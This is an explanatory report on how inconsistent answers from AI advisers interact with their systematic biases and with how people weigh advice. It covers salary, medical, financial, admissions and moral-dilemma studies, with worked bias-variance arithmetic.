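# How output variability from AI advisers can amplify model bias in human decisions

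## What are bias and variability in AI advice, and what would it mean for one to amplify the other?

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a recommendation or an estimate to a person who makes the final decision. People now consult such systems, often general-purpose chatbots, about salaries, investments, purchases and medical symptoms. The advice is biased if the answers tend to err in one direction, and variable if the answers differ when the case is the same. Statisticians usually treat these as separate faults. Variability would amplify bias if it led people who take the advice to make larger systematic errors than the bias alone would cause. Whether this can happen depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what people do with the answers.

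*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) tested what ChatGPT tells a hiring manager who asks what salary to offer. In the prompt, the manager works at Google in the San Francisco Bay Area, is hiring a recent graduate as a Program Manager II, and wants one dollar figure for the opening offer, with no explanation. The researchers varied the candidate's pronouns, university and degree subject, and added a version in which the candidate asks the question. They sent each of the 7,600 resulting prompts 13 times to each of four versions of ChatGPT.

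A real manager would probably send the question once. The answer would be a single draw from a distribution, which is the full set of answers the chatbot could have given, each with its own probability, though it would look like the chatbot's opinion. The same holds for other kinds of advice. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) notes that one prompt can yield different financial recommendations at different times, and *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, concludes that a single response cannot characterize what a system recommends.

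### Lean and scatter

Model bias is a systematic lean in the adviser's answers that remains after averaging many of them. Output variability is the difference between the adviser's answers to the same case, whether from repeated runs, changes of wording or changes of model. *The Benefits of Statistical Noise*, in Behavioral Scientist, credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues with comparing the two to shots at a target. Bias is a tight cluster away from the bull's-eye, and noise, their word for unwanted variability, is a scatter of good hits and wild misses.

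An opening salary offer has no objectively right value, so auditors look for bias by comparing cases that ought to receive the same answer. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) asked four models for salary targets a total of 80,000 times, changing the candidate's first name and pronouns while holding qualifications and experience fixed. On average, every model recommended higher targets for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

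A user would struggle to see that bias in any single answer. Depending on the model, the gap between recommendations for men and women was 0.14 to 0.56 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the recommendations followed a bell curve, a random answer for a man would exceed a random answer for a woman only about 54 to 65 percent of the time. Born and colleagues did not test how users respond, so their figures don't show how the advice affects anyone's pay.

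Where a right answer does exist, bias and variability have an exact relation. Write X for one answer, μ for the average of all the answers and t for the right one. The error X − t equals (X − μ) + (μ − t). Square this and average it over all the answers, and the cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average themselves average zero. What remains is

mean squared error = bias² + variance

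where the bias is μ − t and the variance is the average squared deviation from μ.

Suppose the right offer is $100,000, and a chatbot answers $86,000 half the time and $102,000 the other half. Its average answer is $94,000, so its bias is −$6,000. In thousands of dollars, the squared bias is 36 and the variance is 8² = 64, and these add up to a mean squared error of 100. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same result, since the errors are −14 and +2, and their squares, 196 and 4, average 100. A second chatbot that always answers $94,000 has the same bias but a mean squared error of only 36.

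*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) applies this decomposition to language models by holding one model fixed and, in most tests, drawing at least 30 answers to each question. Multiple-choice answers have no average in the ordinary sense, but the modal answer, the one the adviser gives most often, can stand in for it. Bias then means a tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance means a tendency to pick inconsistently among the options.

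In the formula, bias and variance add. The variable chatbot makes larger errors than the consistent one, but its average answer is no further from the truth. If variable advice makes decisions more *biased*, the added bias must arise between the answer and the decision.

### Where the variability comes from

Random sampling is the most familiar source of variability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution, so two runs can diverge early and end at different figures. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always choose the most probable token, yet answers can still change. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to server load. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers, which can slightly change the sum.

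Rewording a question often changes a model's answers more than repeating it does. In one example from *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), two answers from a small model differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2 percent of the time when the question was reworded with the same meaning. Reordering the answer options can have a similar effect. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), which tested a model that does not generate text, found that the model's answers varied on 9.2 percent of the items in a cybersecurity test across four identical calls and on 37.4 percent across four orderings of the options.

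The choice of model also affects the output. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, attribute about 41 percent of the variance in originality to the model, 36 percent to the prompt and 11 percent to repeated sampling. In salary advice, the median gap between what ChatGPT told candidates to ask for and employers to offer was $7,500 in one version that Geiger and colleagues tested and $25,000 in another. Users do not always choose the version. At the time, ChatGPT switched people to a different model when they exceeded a quota, and Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, points out that providers can alter the systems that run a model without changing its version.

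These sources can count as either bias or variability. If a manager always phrases the question in the same way, the phrasing has the same effect every time and is part of the bias for that manager. Across a thousand managers who each phrase it differently, that effect is variability. Arbuzov (2026) makes the point more generally in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of panels and other procedures built from fallible judges, in which noise that all the judges share acts exactly like a shared bias. Any claim about an adviser's bias therefore needs to state which cases it averages over.

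### From the answers to the decision

A person advised by a biased model sees one or more draws from its distribution of answers, applies some rule for accepting, blending or discarding them, and then decides. That rule determines which of the model's errors affect the decision. In Arbuzov's model, averaging many judgments removes their independent noise but leaves their shared bias. Taking the highest of several judgments of the same item selects the one with the largest upward error, so the selected judgment overestimates even when the judges are unbiased.

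If the manager asks the variable chatbot above twice and uses the lower figure, the offer is $86,000 three times out of four and averages $90,000. The chatbot's bias of −$6,000 has become a bias of −$10,000 in the offers. If the manager uses the higher figure instead, the offers average $98,000 and the bias shrinks to −$2,000. With the consistent chatbot, both rules give an offer of $94,000.

This much follows from the arithmetic, but the arithmetic does not establish which rules people actually use. Arbuzov's judges have no memory, language or strategy, so their behavior cannot establish that either.

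### How experiments measure reliance

Psychologists study the rule with the judge–advisor system, a design they developed for human advice and later applied to AI. A participant makes a first judgment, sees the advice and then makes a final judgment. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) used this design with 89 people, who estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display, saw a machine's estimate, answered again and then learned the true proportion. Reliance is how far a person's decision moves toward the advice. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong.

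For yes-or-no decisions, researchers usually measure the influence of advice by the share of people, or of trials, that switch answers. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed participants arrays of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Participants changed their answer on 32.7 percent of the trials in which an AI disagreed with them and 0.3 percent of those in which it agreed. In a separate experiment with no adviser, people changed their answer about 4 percent of the time, so the advice accounts for most of the switching.

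In trials where the advice matches a person's first judgment, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains. The switching rate therefore doesn't measure the effect of advice that confirms an already biased judgment.

For numerical estimates, researchers compute the weight on advice:

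weight = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A manager who first thinks of $100,000, sees advice of $86,000 and settles on $93,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives it a weight of 0, and adopting it gives it a weight of 1. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested the advice would be good.

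The ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first judgment, because the denominator approaches zero, and studies handle this differently. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops the smallest gaps, cuts the ratios off at 0 and 1, and reports an average weight of 0.41 for a personal AI; fitting a single weight to the pooled data gave 0.55. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) allows ratios from −5 to 5, to capture people who became more confident than the advice. Small differences between published weights may therefore mean very little.

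A more serious problem here is that different ways of using advice can produce the same average weight. Love and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores the advice 70 percent of the time and adopts it completely the other 30 percent. This person's average weight is 0.3, even though they never compromise between the advice and their own judgment. Compromise was the most common strategy in Love and colleagues' own task. Vodrahalli and colleagues propose a two-stage rule in which people first decide whether to use the advice and then how far to move toward it.

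With a variable adviser, the bias depends heavily on which answers the manager adopts. Suppose the manager starts at $100,000 and adopts the variable chatbot's answer on a random 30 percent of occasions. The offers average $98,200, a bias of −$1,800. Now suppose the manager suspects the going rate is too high and adopts only low answers, again on 30 percent of all occasions. The offers average $95,800, a bias of −$4,200, even though the average weight on the advice is still 0.3. This second pattern, following advice more often when it fits what one already believes, is called selective adherence.

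### Two baselines for amplification

Two comparisons are useful for defining amplification. A final decision can be more biased than the adviser's average answer, or more biased than it would have been with an equally biased but consistent adviser. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of variability.

A study can easily find the first kind of amplification without the second. Take a manager whose own first figure is $88,000, already $12,000 too low, and who always moves halfway toward the advice. With the variable chatbot the final offers average $91,000. That is a bias of −$9,000, larger than the chatbot's −$6,000, so the decisions are more biased than the advice. But the consistent chatbot would have led to $91,000 as well. The extra bias came from the manager, and variability contributed none of it. (The advice even helped, since the manager alone would have been $12,000 off.)

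Conversely, the selective manager's bias of −$4,200 is smaller than the chatbot's own bias, but it may be larger than the bias a consistent chatbot would have caused. How much larger depends on how often the manager would adopt the answer of a chatbot that always says $94,000. Adopting it 30 percent of the time gives a bias of −$1,800, a difference of $2,400. But $94,000 is a low answer, and the manager adopted 60 percent of the low answers. At that rate the bias is −$3,600, and the difference shrinks to $600. Calculation alone can't show which rate a real manager would follow.

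Published work often uses a third baseline, the person's own earlier judgments. In the faces experiment, exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but the AI called 65.3 percent of them more sad. Participants called 49.9 percent more sad at the start and 61.4 percent in the last block, judging each array before they saw the AI's answer to it. Glickman and Sharot call this amplification, which is accurate relative to where participants started, but participants did not become more biased than the AI. The comparison group saw other people's answers, which were also less biased than the AI's (54.8 percent more sad), so comparing the groups does not isolate the effect of consistency. Von Felten and colleagues instead use the term "compound human-AI bias", because human and AI biases can interact without one amplifying the other.

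To measure the second kind of amplification, an experiment has to compare the average decisions of two comparable groups of people. The groups' advisers must have the same average lean, but only one adviser's answers should vary.

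## How inconsistent are AI advisers, and do their varying answers lean one way?

Asking an AI adviser the same question many times shows how much its answers vary. Finding out whether they lean one way also requires a known right answer or pairs of cases that should get the same answer. Several published tests have neither, so they measure only how much the answers vary.

### When the right answer is known

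Mesut Cicek, a marketing professor, and his colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times whether research had supported each one. According to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, the free version of ChatGPT-3.5 was right 76.5 percent of the time in 2024, and the free ChatGPT-5 mini was right 80 percent of the time in 2025. ChatGPT gave the correct answer all ten times for only 73 percent of the hypotheses, and for several it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

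ChatGPT's errors leaned heavily toward "true". When research had not supported a hypothesis, ChatGPT answered correctly only 16.4 percent of the time, an error rate of almost 84 percent. Its error rate across all the hypotheses was 20 to 23.5 percent, depending on the year. Since that overall rate averages the supported and unsupported hypotheses, the error rate on supported ones was at most 23.5 percent.

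The accuracy scores conceal this lean because most of the hypotheses were true. Since 84 percent of the answers about unsupported hypotheses were wrong, those hypotheses can have made up at most 28 percent of the set. A larger share would have pushed the overall error rate above the one observed. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 72 percent. "True" is a sensible guess about a published hypothesis, but it is little help to a manager who wants to identify the unsupported ones.

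Repeating the question would not have removed the lean in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT gave at least one wrong answer on 27 percent of the statements. Those statements contributed at most 7 percentage points to its accuracy, so it was right on them about a quarter of the time or less. Choosing at random between two options would have made it right about half the time. On most of these statements, its most common answer was wrong.

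### When there is no agreed answer

Other questions have no right answer against which to measure a lean. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short hospital cases that doctors handle differently in practice. Between March 24 and April 8, 2025, they gave each case to six models five times, using a fresh session each time. Five of the models were general-purpose (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, GPT-4o and GPT-o1), and the sixth, OpenEvidence, specializes in medicine. In the table, consistency is the share of a model's five answers that matched its majority answer.

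| Decision | Majority answer of the six models | All 30 answers | Consistency within each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuse blood when hemoglobin is just under the usual threshold | 4 transfuse, 2 observe | 20 transfuse | 0.6 to 1.0, median 0.8 |
| Restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer | 3 restart, 3 hold | 17 restart | 0.6 to 1.0, median 0.8 |
| Discharge despite a small rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble | 3 discharge, 3 delay | 15 discharge | 0.8 to 1.0, median 1.0 |
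| Give a substitute blood thinner around a procedure | 1 yes, 5 no | 5 yes | 0.6 to 1.0, median 1.0 |

The published counts imply that two answers to the same case disagreed 25 percent of the time when they came from the same model and 47 percent of the time when they came from different models. The difference was clearest in the discharge case, where GPT-4o and OpenEvidence recommended sending the patient home in all five sessions and GPT-o1 and Gemini never did. A doctor who used only one of these four products would get consistent advice on that case, but a hospital whose doctors were divided evenly among them would get an even split.

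Nobody can say which way these answers err, because Landon and colleagues chose cases that had no correct answer. Consistency also isn't evidence that the advice is sound. Gemini advised against discharge every time, and it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

Five sessions are also too few for a perfect score to rule out substantial variation. A model that gave one answer 55 percent of the time and the other 45 percent would still give the more common answer five times in a row in about one test out of 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

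Financial advice also varies widely between products. In a June 2026 study reported by Quartz (2026), Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini, of the University of Georgia and the University of Rome Tor Vergata, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity about emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and investment portfolios. The chatbots' recommended emergency savings ranged from $19,500 to $37,500. According to University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, the advice wasn't necessarily incorrect, so the range alone doesn't show a lean. The advice also differed with the gender and race in the prompt, which is a different kind of evidence from variation between chatbots.

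### Rewording the question

Landon and colleagues kept the wording fixed, which real users rarely do. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) compared the effect of rewording with that of random sampling. They asked five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to advise a president during a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe older models.

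The advice was free text, which makes disagreement hard to count. Shrivastava and colleagues scored how much each pair of answers differed, from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated), using a program that matches words by their meaning in context. They treated 0.25 as a cautious threshold for a real difference in meaning. In each simulation they drew 20 answers to the same prompt and averaged the scores of all 190 pairs. Every model's answers differed by more than synonyms or sentence order could explain.

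The paper's abstract states that rewording a prompt can produce more inconsistency than sampling, but the detailed results support only a narrower claim. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and set the temperature to zero, the answers varied less than repeated answers to one prompt at the default temperature of 1.0. For most models, rewording had about the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.2. Changing the crisis, the countries or the model's role brought variation closer to the level at the default temperature, but such changes might justify different advice.

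Rewording did have a larger effect than repetition for the small model described earlier, so neither source of variability is always greater. Shrivastava and colleagues' scores measure how much answers differ, but not in which direction. Two answers can differ because one is more aggressive or because they recommend different diplomatic steps.

Counting a particular action does give a direction. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a paper from August, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The model chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a nuclear launch. Touchent used prompts in four languages and ran every combination of model, language and situation 30 times. These are some of the launch rates, in percent:

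| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, even contest | 93 | 17 | 90 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, even contest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, already winning | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, already winning | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |

A rate near 50 percent means that the model's choice was close to a coin toss on each run. Differences along a row are the effect of language. With each language weighted equally, language accounts for about 57 percent of the variance in Claude Sonnet's choices in the even contest, and variation between repeated runs accounts for the other 43 percent.

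The effect of language varied by model. Japanese lowered the launch rates of the three Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1, but French and Portuguese raised Gemini's rate when the model was already winning. Five other models launched in at least 68 percent of runs in every language. As with phrasing, the effect of language is bias for someone who always writes in English and variability for an organization that works in several languages.

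Adding one sentence to the prompt could affect the answers as much as changing its language. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English, the model's launch rate in the winning position rose from 40 to 93 percent. When the same English prompt included an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent.

Whether these launches are errors depends on the standard. Touchent designed the game so that a launch guarantees victory and left moral considerations out of the prompt. Answers that advise restraint are therefore mistakes under the game's rules, though most people would want an adviser to give them.

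### When the user's own answer is unreliable

An adviser can also give consistent answers to an inconsistent input. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Person, Different Advice*, an October audit of seven current models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used a US survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take. The survey offered four answers, and 41 percent of the households chose a different one the second time.

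The researchers described 800 of these households to each model twice, changing only the answer about risk, and asked what percentage of their financial assets should be in stocks. The two recommendations differed on average by 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points among households that had changed their answer. Sending an identical prompt twice moved the advice by only 0.6 points (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 4.2 points (Mistral Large 4), so a test that only repeated the prompt would have made all seven models look dependable.

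These swings largely cancel out across households. The average answer rose only from 1.72 to 1.83 on the four-level scale, which would shift the average recommendation by just 2 or 3 points, given how strongly the models respond to each level. The swings are still large for individual clients, especially young ones. The average difference was 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over, partly because younger people changed their answers more often and partly because the models limit how much older clients hold in stocks.

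Some movement is reasonable, since an answer about risk does carry information. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treated each answer as a true attitude plus noise. The best estimate of the attitude then lies between the stated answer and the answer that the client's age, wealth and other facts would predict:

estimate = predicted + λ × (stated − predicted), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

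Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, estimated from the correlation between the two surveys (0.47), and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain (0.21). This makes λ about 0.33, so an answer one level higher should raise the estimate by about a third of a level. The models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this rule would.

That ratio is less certain than the swings themselves. Some households may really have changed their minds, especially since the 2008 financial crisis came between the surveys. The calculation also assumes that a model shows its full response to attitude when it is told that the answer is very reliable. If the answer's reliability were 0.8, the ratio would fall to between 1.1 and 1.5.

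Bakshi and colleagues then tried three ways to steady the advice:

- **A warning.** They told the models that about four in ten people change their answer within two years. This cut the average swing by 4 to 9 points in six models and by 1.4 in GPT-6.1 Sol. But it pulled clients toward a middle allocation. People who had refused all financial risk now received advice to put 22 percent in stocks, up from 4 percent.
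- **More questions.** They added the client's answers to three everyday questions about investing. The swings shrank in most models, but so did the differences between clients, and the average recommendation fell by 6 to 12 points.
- **A clarifying question.** They had the adviser ask whether a changed answer was deliberate. When a scripted client said that it was a mistake, the swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded fully to changes that the client confirmed.

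The warning removed some of the variation in the model's answers but made them lean in one direction, at least for cautious clients who meant what they said. The clarifying question reduced variation without adding this bias because it gave the model new information. That result is a best case, though, since the scripted replies were always clear and real clients may not know why their answer changed.

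### Separating group effects from chance

Matched cases can also reveal a lean for or against a group of people. Besides the gap in salary targets, Born and colleagues found that when the models advised people on what to negotiate for, they gave higher priority to flexibility, caregiving and well-being for women, and to pay, mobility and advancement for men. In *AI Financial Advice*, GPT-5.2's recommendations on spending, saving and investing varied systematically with the user's gender, financial literacy and experience with AI.

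A single changed answer is much weaker evidence of bias. An auditor who swaps a man's name for a woman's and gets a different verdict may have found a bias, or may have drawn a second answer from the same distribution. The auditor can check by rerunning the original case as well.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models that grade customer-service calls. They took 3,000 real transcripts and changed details that should not affect the grade, such as the employee's name, politeness or past scores. They counted how often a yes-or-no verdict flipped after these changes, and compared that with how often it flipped when the model graded the same transcript again.

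Claude 4 Sonnet flipped 5.41 percent of its verdicts after changes to details that should have made no difference, and 1.33 percent on identical reruns, so chance accounts for only a small part of the total. DeepSeek-R1 flipped 10.88 percent after the changes and 9.00 percent on reruns, so most of its flips could be noise. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, never changed its verdict on a rerun but flipped 10.57 percent after the changes.

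Even an excess of flips does not show which group they disadvantage. Suppose that swapping men's names for women's changes 5 verdicts out of 100. If all five change from pass to fail, the women's pass rate is 5 points lower than the men's. If three change from pass to fail and two from fail to pass, the flip rate is the same but the gap is only 1 point. The rerun baseline used by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also does not account for ordinary sensitivity to wording, which could explain some of the flips in tests where they rewrote parts of a transcript.

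A November study, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), addresses both problems using real complaints about US financial companies. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles to suggest writers of different ages, locations, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini (from 2024), GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. To measure the other sources of variation, Priest scored identical texts twice with Jev, put its answer options in all six possible orders, and compared independent rewrites in the same style.

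On 1,000 complaints that Priest had kept back for the final test, the models had a real but tiny lean toward more generous remedies when the writing style suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer. Groups never differed by more than half a percentage point in how often they received money. Yet GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8 percent of the time, GPT-5-mini 6.3 percent and Jev 2.6 to 3.3 percent. The group differences are much smaller because changes in opposite directions cancel out when averaged.

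For Jev, Priest could also estimate where the variation among versions of a complaint came from. The writer's apparent background accounted for 1.6 percent of the variance, counting only effects that appeared with both rewriting models. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47 percent, and the order of the options and rerun noise together accounted for 12 percent. Most of the remaining 39 percent probably reflects the particular paraphrase, though it may include some group effects that differed between the two rewriting models.

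Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the facts. Two other models checked a sample, and one found important changes in 3.3 percent of the rewrites and the other in 11.7 percent. Excluding every rewrite that either model flagged lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on the sampled complaints only slightly, from 5.0 to 4.7 percent.

Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94 percent and its social-status gap by 87 percent, measured on the scale of remedies. The decisions did not become detectably more stable, and two of Jev's small gaps reversed direction.

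## If a person sees only one answer, how far does its random part move the decision?

To measure how much it matters which of a chatbot's possible answers a person sees, an experimenter can take two contradictory answers to the same question, show each to a random half of a group, and compare the two halves' decisions.

### Opposite answers to the same dilemma

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they repeatedly asked it whether the sacrifice is right, opening a new conversation each time and changing only the wording. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it. They kept three of each and showed every participant one of the six. They told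 some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

Participants then judged one of two versions of the problem. In the "switch" version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the bystander has to push a large stranger into the trolley's path. The answer that participants happened to read changed their judgments in both versions. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports that, in the bridge version, pushing seemed right to 63 percent of the people whose ChatGPT answer favored the sacrifice and to 25 percent of those whose answer opposed it. Both answers came from the same chatbot in response to essentially the same question, so the 38-point difference is the effect of which answer people happened to get.

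The effect may be smaller among less attentive readers. Of the 1,851 people recruited, the analysis kept only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was.

Participants underestimated how much the advice influenced them. When Krügel and colleagues asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80 percent said yes. Each participant read a randomly assigned answer, so if people could discount the advice, the judgments they said they would have made without it should have been about the same in both groups. For advice from ChatGPT, these judgments differed between the groups about as much as the actual ones did. Only 67 percent thought the other participants would have made the same judgments without advice.

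The 2025 paper reports a second experiment, with 1,269 people, which found that ChatGPT's arguments were not what persuaded them. ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem by then, so the researchers reused its 2022 answers. When the advice included an argument, 70 percent approved of pushing after favorable advice and 27 percent after unfavorable advice. With a bare recommendation, the figures were 77 and 23 percent, and the differences between the two formats could be due to chance. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it.

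Neither experiment had a group that received no advice, so they show how far apart the two answers moved people but not which answer moved them. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) included such a group. In January 2024, 111 people in Japan answered a set of questions without advice. In February, 1,814 others each answered one of four questions after reading a recommendation that Ikeda attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. GPT-4 wrote the recommendations for both sides on request, so the study tests how people respond to opposite advice, not how often ChatGPT contradicts itself.

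| Question | Choice without advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley to kill one and save five? | 50.5% yes | Moved answers in both directions |
| Push one person off the bridge to save five? | 22.5% yes | No detectable effect |
| Take ¥90,000 now or ¥100,000 in a year? | 50.5% now | Moved answers, except when ChatGPT recommended taking the money now |
| Choose a male surgeon with 20 years' experience or a female surgeon with 30? | 21.6% male | Advice for the man raised his share; advice for the woman changed little |

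The bridge result conflicts with the earlier one. Advice in favor of pushing could have raised the share well above 22.5 percent, but it made no detectable difference. Ikeda suggests that Japanese participants may be especially resistant to arguments for an act that arouses strong negative feelings, but did not test this. The comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one because the people who received no advice took part in a separate, earlier survey.

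The advice was more likely to change the answers of people who find everyday decisions hard and tend to reconsider them. Trust in AI did not predict whose answers changed. But Ikeda identified changes by asking people what they would have chosen without the advice, and Krügel and colleagues had already found that people answer that question inaccurately.

### Equally accurate scores in college admissions

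Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, used this to run a similar comparison on real decisions. In 2022, admissions officers at a selective US university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. The researchers had built two models with the same method and the same kinds of information, one using a single year of past applications and the other using two. In a test on earlier applicants, the first model ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 86.9 percent of the time, and the second did so 87.8 percent.

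The models nevertheless gave different scores to 73.2 percent of the 2022 applicants. For each application, the officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model and did not know which model it was.

Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted 4.4 percent when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.21). It did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened, and it did not appear among applicants whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10.

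Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. That is far less than the 38 points in the bridge problem, but the two numbers are hard to compare because so few of these applicants got in. An effect of one point would have raised an applicant's chance from about 4 percent to 5 percent, an increase of a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out heavy dependence on the score, but not an effect large enough to matter to an applicant.

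It also tests only the random part of the advice. The two models had almost identical average scores, and any bias they shared would have reached the officers whichever score they saw. Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect. The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have taken them seriously but ignored small differences. If the second is right, a bias common to both models could still have affected who got in.

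### Why experts and lay people may differ

Unlike the trolley participants, the officers were professionals, but the tasks also differed. An admissions officer could read essays and recommendation letters, while someone judging the trolley problem had nothing to check the advice against. The university also presented its scores as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, whereas ChatGPT gave a verdict on the dilemma itself.

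*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Both groups identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets changed their answers slightly more than half as often as the public did. They were nearly twice as likely to change when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. The public changed their answers almost as often with one description as with the other.

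Military training may explain this, but the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. The public did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, when people had more experience with AI than in 2022, when the public took it.

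Lay people can be easily swayed when they know little about a subject. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard a recommendation that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had scripted it to agree or disagree with the participant's choice, so the disagreement carried no medical information. Participants still changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of trials where the recommendation contradicted them.

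Being a professional does not guarantee that someone will decide independently of the advice. Lee and colleagues review earlier field studies in which a risk assessment had little overall effect on judges' pretrial decisions, but also one in Virginia in which judges gave longer sentences when risk scores were higher and shorter ones when they were lower. The Virginia judges relied on the scores less over time. There is better evidence that people resist a random answer because they have good information of their own and the freedom to act on it than because they are experts.

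### Evidence for selective adherence

Selective adherence concerns which advice people follow, rather than how much they follow advice overall. In a well-known test from public administration research, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were more inclined to follow it when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. There was no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and from a human expert, and no sign that people trusted the algorithm too much in general.

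The researchers did not find the selective pattern when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants. They suspected that a recent national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made the officials more alert to this kind of bias.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) looked for a similar tendency in pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The analysis counted the AI as agreeing with the pathologist if their estimates were within 15 percentage points. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' summary, advice that matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate reinforced the mistake. But the analysis included only final estimates that were more than five points off. It left out cases where the advice led to a good answer, so it can show how errors survive but not whether the advice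 did more harm than good.

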